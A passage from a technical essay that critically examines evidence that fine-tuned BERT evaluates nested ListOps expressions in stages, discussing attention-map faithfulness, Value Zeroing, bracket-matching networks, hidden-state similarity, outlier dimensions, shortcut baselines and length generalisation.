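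Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them, by giving them to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from the network trained to attend differently. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. They also checked whether the task needs attention at all. On one news dataset, forcing the attention to be uniform lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so no attention map could explain much there.

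Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one reflects how the network reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, but they accept that their results should make people cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that researchers who want to know which input tokens matter use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still predicted that the debate would not end soon.

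None of these tests can establish that BERT solves nested operations in stages, because that claim concerns the order of the computation. The 4 determines the answer to `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 7] 3]` under both staged evaluation and a running computation, so even a perfectly faithful ranking of the input tokens by importance would not show which method the network uses.

### A better measure of influence

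*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced a measure called Value Zeroing, which covers a whole layer instead of the attention weights alone. To find out how much token i depends on token j in a layer, the method replaces the value vector of token j with zeros in every head. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. The rest of the layer then runs as usual, including the feed-forward network, and the score is the cosine distance between the new output for token i and the original one:

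$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\!\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j},\,\tilde{x}_i\right)$$

A score of 0 means that removing token j's information does not change the direction of token i's vector. In the invented example above, removing the 4 would probably give a low score despite its weight of 0.70.

The researchers tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the grammar of another. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT chooses correctly between such pairs 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after it, so it must be using the deciding word. Value Zeroing identified that word better than the other measures of mixing within a layer did, and raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

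In another test, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much BERT's confidence in the correct answer fell. In the fine-tuned network, this drop had a rank correlation of 0.31 with Value Zeroing scores, 0.14 with scores from the measure by Kobayashi and colleagues, and −0.07 with raw attention. Even the highest correlation is modest, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no known ground truth for such scores.

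Value Zeroing would suit the BERT study well. For the list above, it could show in which layers the MIN token's vector depends on the 9, the 4 and the 7, and in which layers the MAX token's vector depends on the position that might hold the result. The findings would fit staged evaluation if the first dependence appeared in lower layers than the second. The scores still wouldn't show whether the information passed on was the value 4 or only the three digits.

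### Networks that match brackets

The closest study with nested input is *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It uses Dyck languages, which are sets of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types. A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. The network reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. After `([]`, for example, the only possible closing bracket is `)`.

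The textbook method for matching nested brackets uses a stack, a list to which items are added and removed only at the end. The program adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it on reaching the matching closing bracket, so the last item is always the next bracket to close. A transformer could do something similar by attending to the most recent unclosed bracket. Ebrahimi and others reported such stack-like attention in trained networks in 2020, and seeing it in an attention map would persuade a reader that the network parses its input.

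Wen and colleagues asked whether a network needs such attention. They considered transformers with two layers in which the output of the first layer for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Under mild conditions, they proved that such a network can predict perfectly for strings of any length only if its second layer satisfies a balance condition:

$$\left(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}}\right)^{\top}W_K^{\top}W_Q\left(e_{r}-e_{s}\right)=0$$

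Here e_open and e_close are the hidden states of an opening bracket and its partner after layer 1, and e_r and e_s are those of any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. W_K and W_Q are the matrices that produce keys and queries. The equation means that the scores of an opening bracket and its partner (their attention before the softmax step) differ by the same amount whichever of these closing brackets attends to them.

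A constant gap between attention scores means a constant ratio between attention weights, which lets a completed pair of brackets cancel out. Suppose each closing bracket receives three times as much attention as its opening bracket, and the opening bracket's value vector is three times as long and points in the opposite direction. Weights of 0.1 for the opening bracket and 0.3 for the closing bracket then give 0.1 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 0, and weights of 0.02 and 0.06 also give zero. All completed pairs drop out of the sum, leaving only the brackets that are still open.

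To show that the condition is necessary, Wen and colleagues imagined inserting the same completed pair into a string repeatedly. The correct prediction stays the same because the pair doesn't affect which brackets are still open. But if each pair left even a small remainder, the remainders would add up and eventually overwhelm the information about the open brackets. They also proved an approximate version for networks that are nearly perfect on strings of limited length, in which the permitted remainder shrinks as the strings get longer.

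The condition restricts the attention surprisingly little. If W_K and W_Q contain only zeros, every score is 0, the equation holds, and each bracket attends equally to everything before it. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with such uniform attention in both layers can generate a Dyck language of limited depth at any length. Its first layer works out the depth of each bracket by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. In the second layer, take the string `([]`, preceded by a start token whose value vector is zero. If the round bracket has value vector a, the opening square bracket b and the closing one −b, uniform attention gives

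$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(0+a+b-b\right)=\tfrac{1}{4}a$$

Only the round bracket is left, so the feed-forward network can determine that the next closing bracket is `)`. This network's attention map is completely flat. The value vectors contain the information about which brackets belong together, and an attention map doesn't show them. When Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed this way, accuracy was above 99%.

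### What training produces

Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer networks with one attention head per layer, because a theorem about possible networks doesn't establish which ones training will produce. The strings had two types of bracket, a depth of at most 4 and fewer than 28 symbols. All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training. Their second-layer attention patterns varied with the random starting values, the learning rate and the way the network represented positions, and most of the patterns were not stack-like.

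The researchers measured this variation by summing the squared differences between two networks' attention maps for the same string and averaging over 40 random starts. The difference was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without it. Two random maps differ by 2.85 on average, so the trained networks' maps differed nearly as much as random ones. Restricting the first layer to type and depth reduced the figure to 0.24, so a network's starting point and design can make its attention much more reproducible.

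In one setting with three-layer networks, the average difference between attention maps from different training runs was 0.07 in the first layer, 5.07 in the second and 24.06 in the third, compared with 3.33 for random maps. Trained maps can differ more than random ones because two maps that focus sharply on different tokens are further apart than two that spread their attention over many tokens. The first layer was close to uniform in every run. The variation was in the upper layers, which is also where the interesting patterns in the BERT study are.

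Wen and colleagues also found tidy attention maps that misleadingly suggested a network was analysing the structure of its input. They trained a four-layer network to copy its input, which it did with more than 96% accuracy. One layer attended to brackets of a particular type and another to closing brackets, although copying doesn't require any analysis of structure. Each layer of a transformer adds its attention output to the token's existing vector, so a token can reach the output without any help from attention.

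BERT is much larger than the bracket networks and attends in both directions. Those networks had only a few layers, were trained from scratch, saw only the tokens to the left and, in the main experiments, predicted the next bracket. Because every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained parameters, BERT's maps may vary less between runs than those of the bracket networks, much as restricting the first layer reduced the variation there. The bracket task also has no values to compute. It requires only a weak form of hierarchy, tracking which brackets belong together, and most of the maps did not show even that. Wen and colleagues note that larger networks can represent the same solutions, since extra layers can pass their input on unchanged, but which solution BERT learns has to be tested.

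### Reading BERT's maps

An attention map can also be flat when a network reduces a list correctly. Suppose the MIN token in `[MIN 9 4 7]` attends equally to the three digits, and each digit's value vector points in a different direction. The token receives the average of the three vectors, and the feed-forward network can then pick out the smallest digit. A higher layer could use this result for staged evaluation, but the 4 would be no brighter than the 9 or the 7 on the map. An untidy map, like those for vertical and diagonal lines in tic-tac-toe, is therefore not evidence that BERT lacks a systematic method.

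The clear maps in layer 10 are more useful as a source of hypotheses, because later experiments can examine that layer and the digit the maps highlight. But the maps may be specific to one training run, since the published ones presumably come from one fine-tuned network per task.

An easy check would be to repeat the fine-tuning with different random starts for the classifier and a different order of examples. If some runs reached the same 95% without the highlights, or with highlights in another layer, the pattern in layer 10 would be peculiar to one network. If it appeared in every run, it would be a stable result of training BERT on this task. As the copying network shows, a stable pattern could still be irrelevant to the answer.

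## What does the grouping of tokens in the last layer show?

Ballout and colleagues also compared the tokens' hidden states. In the last layer, the tokens most similar to each other are roughly those a person would have left after reducing the sub-lists by hand, which the researchers take as further evidence of a hierarchical strategy. The grouping suggests that BERT distinguishes these tokens from the rest, although the similarity measure can mislead. The grouping probably has no effect on the answer, because BERT's standard classifier uses only [CLS] from the last layer.

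### The similarity matrix

Let H be the matrix whose rows are the hidden states of all n tokens after a given layer, so that it has n rows and 768 columns. The similarity matrix is

$$S=HH^{\top},\qquad S_{ij}=h_i\cdot h_j=\sum_{d=1}^{768}h_{id}\,h_{jd}$$

Each entry in the matrix S is the dot product of two tokens' hidden states. In the heatmap of S, dark blue marks high similarity and light yellow marks low similarity.

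In layer 1, the digits resemble one another wherever they stand in the list. The researchers attribute this to BERT's original training, which had already given numbers similar vectors. For layer 12 they use this list:

```
[MAX 3
    [MIN 0 5 3 4 5]    (comes to 0)
    [MIN 1 8 6 4 5]    (comes to 1)
    5 9
]
```

Reducing both sub-lists leaves `[MAX 3 0 1 5 9]`, and the answer is 9. According to the researchers, the tokens of this reduced list and the two MIN operators are the most similar to each other in layer 12. The other eight digits of the sub-lists are not in this group. A second list, which reduces to `[MAX 3 5 4 1 5 9]`, shows the same pattern. The researchers call the pattern common but don't report how many lists show it.

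The digits' values alone can't explain the group, because the list contains four 5s and only the outer one belongs to it. But BERT only has to track brackets to separate the outer digits from the inner ones, and that is hierarchy in the weak sense. The 0 and the 1 are the interesting members because picking them out seems to require finding a minimum.

However, both come directly after their operator, so the same group can also be described as all outer digits plus the first digit after each operator, without referring to a minimum. Marking first digits would also be useful to BERT because FIRST is one of the four operators it was trained on. A list with its smallest digit in the middle, such as `[MIN 5 3 0 4 5]`, would distinguish between the two descriptions.

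### Length and direction

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as on the angle between them. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

For example, four tokens might have the vectors p = (1, 0), q = (1, 0), r = (4, 3) and s = (0, 5). The vectors p and q are identical, while r and s are five times as long and point in clearly different directions.

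| Pair | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1 | 1.0 |
| p and r | 4 | 0.8 |
| r and s | 15 | 0.6 |

The two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders. On a heatmap of dot products, r and s would look like a close group, and p would look more similar to r than to its own duplicate. A dark block in S can therefore appear simply because some tokens have long vectors.

BERT's design limits this problem because each layer ends with a normalisation step that gives every vector the same length (√768, about 27.7). The step then multiplies each dimension by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. If all the scales were equal and the biases were zero, S would be cosine similarity times a constant. Differences in length must therefore come from unequal scales and the biases.

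Anyone who has S can check how much vector length matters here by converting the matrix to cosines. Its diagonal contains each token's squared length, so the conversion only requires dividing each entry S_ij by √(S_ii S_jj).

### A few large dimensions

Cosine similarity corrects for vector length, but a few of the 768 dimensions can still determine it. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If both vectors also have the value 10 in a third dimension, their cosine rises to 100/101, or about 0.99, although they differ as much as before in the first two.

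Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that this happens in BERT-base before fine-tuning. They split each cosine into the contributions of the individual dimensions, which for dimension d is

$$\frac{u_d\,v_d}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

and averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If all dimensions contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total. They also removed the largest contributor, calculated the cosines again, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

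| Layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 34% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 21% |

In layer 12, whether two tokens look similar depends mostly on one of the vector's 768 dimensions. In layer 1, the other dimensions determine most of the differences between pairs. The dot product adds up the same products without dividing them, so the same dimension should also weigh heavily in S. The published heatmap for layer 1 may therefore reflect most of the vector, and the one for layer 12 little more than a single dimension.

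These figures come from English text, and fine-tuning on lists could have changed them, but it probably didn't remove the large dimensions. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks with four random starts each. They found that the same small set of dimensions repeatedly had at least five times the average variance across tasks and starts.

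The large dimensions are harder to interpret. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the values in these dimensions depend strongly on a token's position and on punctuation, particularly the full stop. Lists are full of brackets, which are punctuation in the text BERT was trained on, so a group in S could partly reflect where the brackets are.

But the large dimensions matter to the network's performance. *BERT Busters* (2021) traces them to scales and biases that are both large in the same dimension throughout the network, and reports that disabling a few of these dimensions badly damages performance. Rudman and colleagues classified sentences by applying a threshold to a single dimension of the fine-tuned network. The dimension with the highest variance gave an average accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 83.6% for the whole network. On one task, the fifth-largest dimension did almost as well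 as the whole network. All five tasks had only two classes, and a single threshold couldn't separate ten digits, but a large dimension in the list network may still hold information about the answer.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the hidden states before comparing them, which means subtracting each dimension's mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. The large dimensions then count no more than the others. Standardising brought the similarities between vectors closer to human ratings on four sets of word pairs, in every layer except the early ones.

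A quicker check is to use the distance between two vectors, which also follows from S:

$$\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2=S_{ii}+S_{jj}-2S_{ij}$$

If all tokens have the same value in a dimension, that dimension adds nothing to the distances between them. In BERT's layer 12, removing the dimension with the highest variance barely changed the distances. The new distances explained 99% of the variation in the original ones, compared with only 43% in layer 11. If the tokens of the reduced list are also close together by distance in layer 12, a single dominant dimension is unlikely to be the reason.

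### Which hidden states reach the classifier

Even a real group in layer 12 matters to the answer only if the classifier reads the tokens in it. Ballout and colleagues used the BERT-base implementation from Hugging Face, a company that maintains a widely used software library of language models. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, the model passes the output of the last layer to a component called the pooler. The library's documentation explains that the pooler takes the hidden state of the first token, which is [CLS], and applies a linear layer and a tanh function. The standard class for classifying sequences adds one more linear layer, which gives the scores of the ten digits:

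$$\text{scores}=W\tanh\!\left(P\,h^{(12)}_{\mathrm{CLS}}+b\right)+c$$

This formula uses no other token's layer-12 state, so replacing those states with zeros after layer 12 has run would not change BERT's answer.

Ballout and colleagues don't name the class they used, but they describe [CLS] as the token that collects information from the whole input for classification. They therefore probably used the standard class, and the rest of this argument assumes they did. If they instead averaged the last hidden states of all tokens, every token in the group would contribute to the classification.

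The layer-11 states can affect the answer because [CLS] attends to all of them in layer 12. A digit's layer-11 state can change both what it contributes to [CLS] and the weight it receives. So the similarity matrix for layer 11 is the last one in which a group of digits could matter to the answer. Likewise, only attention from [CLS] can affect the answer in layer 12, and the published attention maps do not show that token.

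BERT has no attention layers after layer 12, so by then it has to have finished comparing the numbers in `[MAX 3 0 1 5 9]`, with the result in the [CLS] vector. At best, the group is left over from a step that BERT has already completed. The researchers instead compare it with the last step before a person solves the list, when only the MAX remains to be computed.

Fine-tuning doesn't directly optimize this grouping either, because it adjusts the parameters according to how they affect the scores, and the digits' layer-12 states don't affect the scores. The digits pass through the same feed-forward network as [CLS], but in layer 12 only the network's effect on [CLS] influences training. BERT's original training used the last hidden states of ordinary tokens to predict hidden words, so part of the pattern in layer 12 may be older than the list task.

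### Leftover steps or a shared answer

A pattern that BERT doesn't use can still be evidence of what it computed earlier. Each layer adds to a token's vector, so the layer-12 states keep much of what the lower layers produced. If the group still appears under a better measure of similarity, BERT must have distinguished the outer 5 from the three inner 5s, and the 0 from the other digits in its sub-list, by layer 12. It may have done so in a layer early enough for the distinctions to be used.

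The two MIN operators fit the group less easily, because a person who had reduced the sub-lists would have crossed them out. BERT might store the value of a sub-list at its operator's position, as the hand-built network of Ito and colleagues does. The MIN tokens would then belong in the group because they would hold the 0 and the 1. Or they might resemble MAX only because all three are operators.

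The tokens could also be similar because they have all received the same information. Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), who developed *PoWER-BERT* to make BERT faster, took a BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and read its prediction from other tokens' last hidden states instead of from [CLS]. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, from 92.4%. They attribute this to diffusion of information, in which attention mixes the tokens until they carry much the same content. They also report that the average cosine similarity between tokens rises from layer to layer, but this is weaker evidence because a single dimension can produce most of such a rise.

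If the same thing happens with lists, the group may consist of tokens that have picked up the final answer. Diffusion wouldn't explain why eight of the inner digits stay outside the group, unless the answer reaches some tokens sooner than others. Applying the trained pooler and classifier to each token's layer-12 state would help test this explanation. If the 3, the 0, the 1 and the 5 all gave 9, the group would be the tokens that the answer had reached. If the first MIN gave 0 and the second gave 1, that would suggest that they store the values of their sub-lists.

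Ballout and colleagues show the matrix only for layers 1 and 12, which leaves out the layers where any stages would occur. Deeper lists could help distinguish staged evaluation from a simpler rule. In `[MAX 2 [MIN 5 [MAX 1 8 3] 6] 3]`, the inner MAX comes to 8, the MIN to 5 and the whole list to 5. The remaining digits are 2, 5, 8, 6 and 3 after the first reduction, and 2, 5 and 3 after the second. If BERT evaluates the list in stages, the 8 should therefore join the group in some middle layer and leave it by a higher one. A rule such as "mark the outer digits and the first digit after each operator" would never include the 8.

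### Token clusters in question answering

Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) had already followed BERT's tokens through the layers in this way on another task, question answering. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, they fine-tuned BERT on three datasets, reduced the hidden states in each layer to two dimensions and plotted every token as a point. They describe four phases. In one of the examples they use to illustrate these phases, the text includes the sentences "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats", and the question is what Emily is afraid of.

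In the early layers, tokens cluster by topic. In the middle layers, "Emily" joins a cluster with "wolf" and "wolves". In higher layers, the words of the question move close to "Wolves are afraid of cats". In the last layers, most of these clusters dissolve, and "cats" is separated from all the other tokens. Van Aken and colleagues compare the phases to human reasoning, as the BERT study does, but they add that BERT processes the whole input at once and can run several phases at the same time.

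The two networks produce their answers differently, so the last phase is not a clear precedent for the list result. In most of these experiments, the classifier had to mark where the answer begins and ends in the text, so it read the last hidden state of every token. Training such a classifier directly pushes the answer's vector away from the others. Training a list classifier that reads only [CLS] does not directly separate the answer digit's vector in this way. The groupings also differ, since the 9 in the list example is grouped with the other remaining digits instead of standing apart from them.

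The question-answering study also did more to support what its plots showed. Two-dimensional plots can show clusters that don't exist in the full space, so van Aken and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on the complete vectors and found matching groups. They also trained probes on every layer of both the fine-tuned networks and BERT without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning hardly changed how well the probes could identify names or link different mentions of the same thing, so much of what the middle layers seemed to be doing for the task was there before fine-tuning. If they had probed only the fine-tuned networks, they could easily have attributed it to the training on questions.

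Position also influenced how tokens grouped. In layer 7 of one network, tokens clustered by the sentence they came from. Digits from the same sub-list could likewise have similar representations because of their positions, even if BERT had not parsed any brackets.

Van Aken and colleagues also looked at wrong answers. When BERT was confidently wrong, the phases usually appeared as normal but centred on the wrong answer. When it was unsure, most tokens stayed in one large cluster. The paper on *VisBERT*, a tool for viewing these plots, reports the same link between blurred clusters and low confidence (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020). Ballout and colleagues show no similarity matrix for a list that BERT got wrong. If the group reflects BERT's own computation, then for some wrong answers it should contain the wrong digit from a sub-list.

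### Controls for the list result

As with the attention maps, the simplest control is to run the same lists through BERT before fine-tuning. The comparison should use standardised vectors in both networks, since fine-tuning may change the size of the large dimensions.

A better control would compare the same token before and after a change to the input. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, swapped two neighbouring words in English sentences and measured how far each token's vector moved. The average distance for the swapped words over a whole test set changed from layer to layer in much the same way as a probe's accuracy at detecting the swap. Because each token was compared with itself, differences between words could not produce the result.

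For lists, the change should alter a digit's role while leaving the digit and its position alone. Replacing the 1 in the example with a 7 gives

```
[MAX 3 [MIN 0 5 3 4 5] [MIN 7 8 6 4 5] 5 9]
```

The second MIN list now evaluates to 4 instead of 1. If the group consists of sub-list values, the 4 in that list should move towards the outer digits, while the 5 beside it should not. If the 7 joins the group instead, the group contains whatever digit follows an operator. The final answer is still 9, so a change in the answer can't explain either movement.

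Ballout and colleagues would also need a score over many lists. For each digit t in a sub-list, one could average its similarity to the outer digits,

$$m(t)=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\cos(z_t,z_o)$$

where O is the set of outer digits and z is a standardised hidden state. The score would be the share of sub-lists in which the digit with the highest m(t) is the sub-list's value. Random choice would get both sub-lists of the original example right only one time in 25, but always picking the digit after the operator would get both right. The score would therefore have to beat that rule as well, over lists in which the value is equally likely to stand anywhere. A score for layer 11 would be more useful than one for layer 12.

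## Do BERT's accuracy and its results on longer lists point to staged evaluation or to shortcuts?

BERT probably evaluates at least some sub-lists, because a rule that ignores the inner brackets would be unlikely to reach its 95.1% accuracy on modified ListOps. The score doesn't show how many levels BERT evaluates, and the steep drop in accuracy on longer lists is hard to reconcile with a method that works at any depth. Most of the published example lists don't help settle this, because simple shortcuts also solve them.

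### The scores in context

BERT scored 61.6% on ListOps. In Nangia and Bowman's experiments, an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads left to right, scored 74.4%, and a network given the correct parses scored 98.7%. Two networks that had to find their own parse trees scored 64.8% and 61.0%, so BERT's accuracy is close to that of networks that failed to learn the parse.

The comparison is rough because BERT had already learned from English text and the two groups generated their lists differently. Nangia and Bowman give an average tree depth of 9.6, but their trees add a level for every element of a list, so this figure doesn't measure nesting depth. Ballout and colleagues don't report the depth of their lists.

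Length itself seems to matter little when a network trains and tests on lists of similar length. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets*, fine-tuned several language models on ListOps. BERT scored 63.5% on lists of 200 to 500 tokens. T5, which has a second stack of layers for producing output, scored 65.4% on those lists and 64.2% on lists of 500 to 2,000 tokens.

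The same study compared T5 with a smaller version that has 6 layers per stack instead of 12. On the longest lists, the smaller version scored 63.4%, less than a point below the larger one. If T5 evaluated lists in stages, halving its layers would leave it fewer stages, and it should fail on more of the deeply nested lists. So either few of the longest lists need many stages, or T5 gets most of its correct answers in some other way.

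### Picking out a digit or computing a new one

Ballout and colleagues observed that BERT couldn't solve the modular addition in ListOps, but they give no scores by operator. Suppose that each of the four operators is the root operator in a quarter of the lists, and that BERT guesses at random whenever it is SUM. Its accuracy on the other lists would then be

$$\frac{0.616-0.25\times 0.1}{0.75}\approx 79\%$$

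So the failure at addition could explain a large part of the errors on ListOps, but not all of them.

Addition is harder than the other operators for small transformers too. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) measured how large a network has to be to learn each operator. Each network was a single transformer layer run four times, and the expressions had at most three elements per list and a nesting depth of 2. MAX and MIN needed the fewest parameters and the median somewhat more, while modular addition needed about ten times as many as the easiest operators.

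Training on addition together with easier operators reduced the necessary size by a factor of 2 to 7. Both and colleagues attribute this to properties of numbers, such as their order, learned from the easier operators. When they replaced the addition table with a random one, training with MAX and MED made the task harder.

BERT is far larger than these networks, and it learned SUM alongside MAX, MIN and MED, which should have helped. But the small networks wrote out every reduction before giving the answer, because solving nested expressions directly had proved difficult. BERT has to give the answer without writing out any steps, and its lists contain many more digits. Its failure could therefore come from the arithmetic, the nesting or both. Testing it on single-level sums such as `[SUM 3 4 5]` would help separate the two.

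SUM would also have been the best test of staged evaluation, because every element affects the result. If a network gets one sub-list wrong by 1, the sum is wrong, but MAX often still returns the correct digit. Like SUM, MED can require a digit that isn't in the list, since it averages the middle two when the number of elements is even. Modified ListOps has neither operator, so BERT could simplify a list just by marking which digits to keep.

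In `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 7] 3]`, BERT would mark the 2, the 4 and the 3. If it then compares these three digits, it is evaluating the list in stages, using marks instead of writing new values. If it gets the answer another way, the marks are a by-product. The marks look the same on an attention map in both cases.

Selection also allows methods that are always correct but don't work from the inside out. In `[FIRST [LAST 4 [MAX 3 8 6]] 9 1]`, FIRST and LAST depend only on position, so a network can discard the 9 and the 1, then the 4, and then compare the 3, the 8 and the 6. It would start with the root operator, which staged evaluation applies last. A network can also merge nested operators of the same kind. The value of `[MAX 2 [MAX 3 8] 1]` is the largest of its four digits, so its two levels need only one step.

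### Is 10% the right chance level?

Ballout and colleagues compare BERT's scores with a "10% random chance". That is correct for random guessing among ten digits, but a network can do better by learning which answers are common. The probability that n random digits include a 9, which makes 9 their maximum, is

$$P(\max=9)=1-0.9^{\,n}$$

The largest of five random digits is 9 about 41% of the time, and the largest of ten is 9 about 65% of the time. By symmetry, the minimum is 0 equally often. Nangia and Bowman describe ListOps as a balanced ten-way task, but the procedure they describe balances the operators, and this alone would leave too many answers of 9 and 0.

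The table below gives the expected scores of two rules that ignore all the digits. These scores hold if the four operators are equally common as root operators and the elements of the outermost list have random values. The second rule answers 9 for MAX, 0 for MIN, 4 for MED and an arbitrary digit for the remaining operator.

| Rule | Modified ListOps, 5 elements | Modified ListOps, 10 elements | ListOps, 5 elements | ListOps, 10 elements |
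|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 9 | 15% | 21% | 13% | 19% |
| Read only the root operator | 25% | 38% | 28% | 42% |

These baselines change how we should interpret some published scores. Tay and colleagues tested eleven transformers without pretraining on their long version of ListOps. Four scored between 15.8% and 18.0%, no better than a constant answer might score. The best reached 37.3%, and Tay and colleagues took the large gap over random chance as a sign that such networks were learning the task, but the networks may have learned little more than to read the first operator.

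BERT's 61.6% and 95.1% are well above both rules.

### Rules that ignore the inner brackets

A stronger shortcut applies the root operator to the outer digits and skips every sub-list. Suppose the root operator is MAX and the outermost list has ten elements, seven digits and three sub-lists. The rule is right when the largest outer digit, v, is at least as large as all three sub-list values. If those values are random digits too, the probability is

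$$\sum_{v=0}^{9}\left[\left(\tfrac{v+1}{10}\right)^{7}-\left(\tfrac{v}{10}\right)^{7}\right]\left(\tfrac{v+1}{10}\right)^{3}\approx 0.81$$

The first factor is the probability that the largest outer digit is exactly v, and the second is the probability that no sub-list exceeds v. MIN gives the same result. For FIRST, the rule is right whenever the first element is a digit, which happens 70% of the time, and in 10% of the remaining cases, so its overall accuracy is 73%.

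| Sub-lists among the ten elements | MAX or MIN | FIRST or LAST | All four operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 64% | 55% | 59% |
| 8 | 30% | 28% | 29% |

None of these figures comes near 95.1%, which is the best evidence in the accuracy scores that BERT uses the contents of sub-lists.

But BERT may not need to evaluate many levels. Suppose a network evaluates the outermost list and the sub-lists directly inside it, but ignores all deeper brackets. If every list has seven digits and three sub-lists, the network gets each sub-list right about 77% of the time. When the outermost operator is FIRST, the network's accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.77, or 93%, and it is roughly the same for the other operators. On such lists, evaluating two levels would give a score within about two points of BERT's. If half of the elements were sub-lists, two levels would give only about 80% for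 FIRST, and BERT would have to evaluate deeper levels to reach its actual score. Ballout and colleagues don't report how many elements are sub-lists, but a short program could score all these rules on their 2,000 test lists.

The lists they use to illustrate BERT's strategy, shown here without the contents of their sub-lists, are mostly ones that simple rules solve:

| Published list | Answer | Largest digit anywhere | Root operator on outer digits |
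|---|---|---|---|
| `[MAX 2 3 [MIN …] 1 [FIRST …] 8]` | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| `[FIRST 2 3 [MAX …] 0 [MIN …]]` | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| `[MAX 3 [MIN …] [MIN …] 5 9]` | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| `[LAST 2 3 4 5 [MAX …] [MIN …] [MAX …] [MIN …]]` | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Another published list reduces to `[MAX 3 5 4 1 5 9]`. Since its answer is 9, taking the largest digit must give the right answer, and so must the constant answer for MAX. The LAST list is the only one on which both rules in the table fail, and a single MIN over its last five digits is enough to solve it.

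BERT's correct answers to most of these lists therefore say nothing about how it reached them.

### What happens on longer lists

Ballout and colleagues reasoned that if BERT had found a general strategy, it should also work on lists longer than those in training. They trained BERT on lists of 20 to 50 tokens and tested it on lists in three length ranges.

| Training length | Test length | Modified ListOps | ListOps |
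|---|---|---|---|
| 20–50 | 20–50 | 99.9% | 68.0% |
| 20–50 | 50–200 | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| 20–50 | 200–400 | 52.5% | 30.1% |
| 200–400 | 200–400 | 95.1% | 61.6% |

They conclude that BERT generalises because of its strategy, since all the scores are well above 10%. The 30.1% on ListOps is weak support, because reading only the root operator could give 28% to 42%. The 76.1% and 52.5% on modified ListOps are above what that rule gives, but within the range for the rule that skips all sub-lists. Such a rule can't explain the 99.9% on short lists unless very few of their answers depend on a sub-list. BERT may use a better method on short lists and a cruder one when that method fails.

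A general method for staged evaluation should lose little accuracy on longer lists if the network has enough layers. BERT makes almost no mistakes on short modified lists but gets nearly half of the longest ones wrong. The same architecture reaches 95.1% accuracy on the longest lists when trained on them, so most of this loss comes from what BERT learned on the short lists.

One possible explanation is depth. If each list again has ten elements, three of them sub-lists except at the innermost level, it has 45 tokens at a nesting depth of 2, 144 at a depth of 3 and 441 at a depth of 4, counting an opening bracket and its operator as one token. BERT may therefore have seen few lists deeper than 2 in training and then been tested mostly on deeper ones. But a network that had learned to evaluate two levels and ignored the rest would still score about 93% on these idealised lists. Unless the real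 lists contain many more sub-lists, something else must also have gone wrong.

BERT's position embeddings are a likely cause of the low scores on long lists. BERT adds a learned vector to each token for its position in the input, with a separate vector for each of up to 512 positions. Training on lists of at most 50 tokens changes the rest of the network but doesn't adapt the vectors for later positions to the task. An otherwise sound method could fail at position 150 because BERT had never applied it there, so the low scores don't prove that BERT uses a shortcut either.

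Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, separated length from depth on ListOps. They trained networks from scratch on up to a million lists of 5 to 40 tokens, nested at most 3 deep. Two of their transformers differed only in how they represented position: one used ALiBi, which reduces attention scores in proportion to distance, and the other added a fixed wave pattern for each position. The results below are for lists with at most nine elements.

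| Network | 21–40 tokens, maximum depth 3 | 61–80 tokens, maximum depth 3 | 21–40 tokens, maximum depth 5 | 61–80 tokens, maximum depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ALiBi | 85.1% | 55.1% | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Transformer, wave pattern | 89.6% | 9.8% | 45.2% | 9.7% |
| LSTM | 79.3% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 37.2% |

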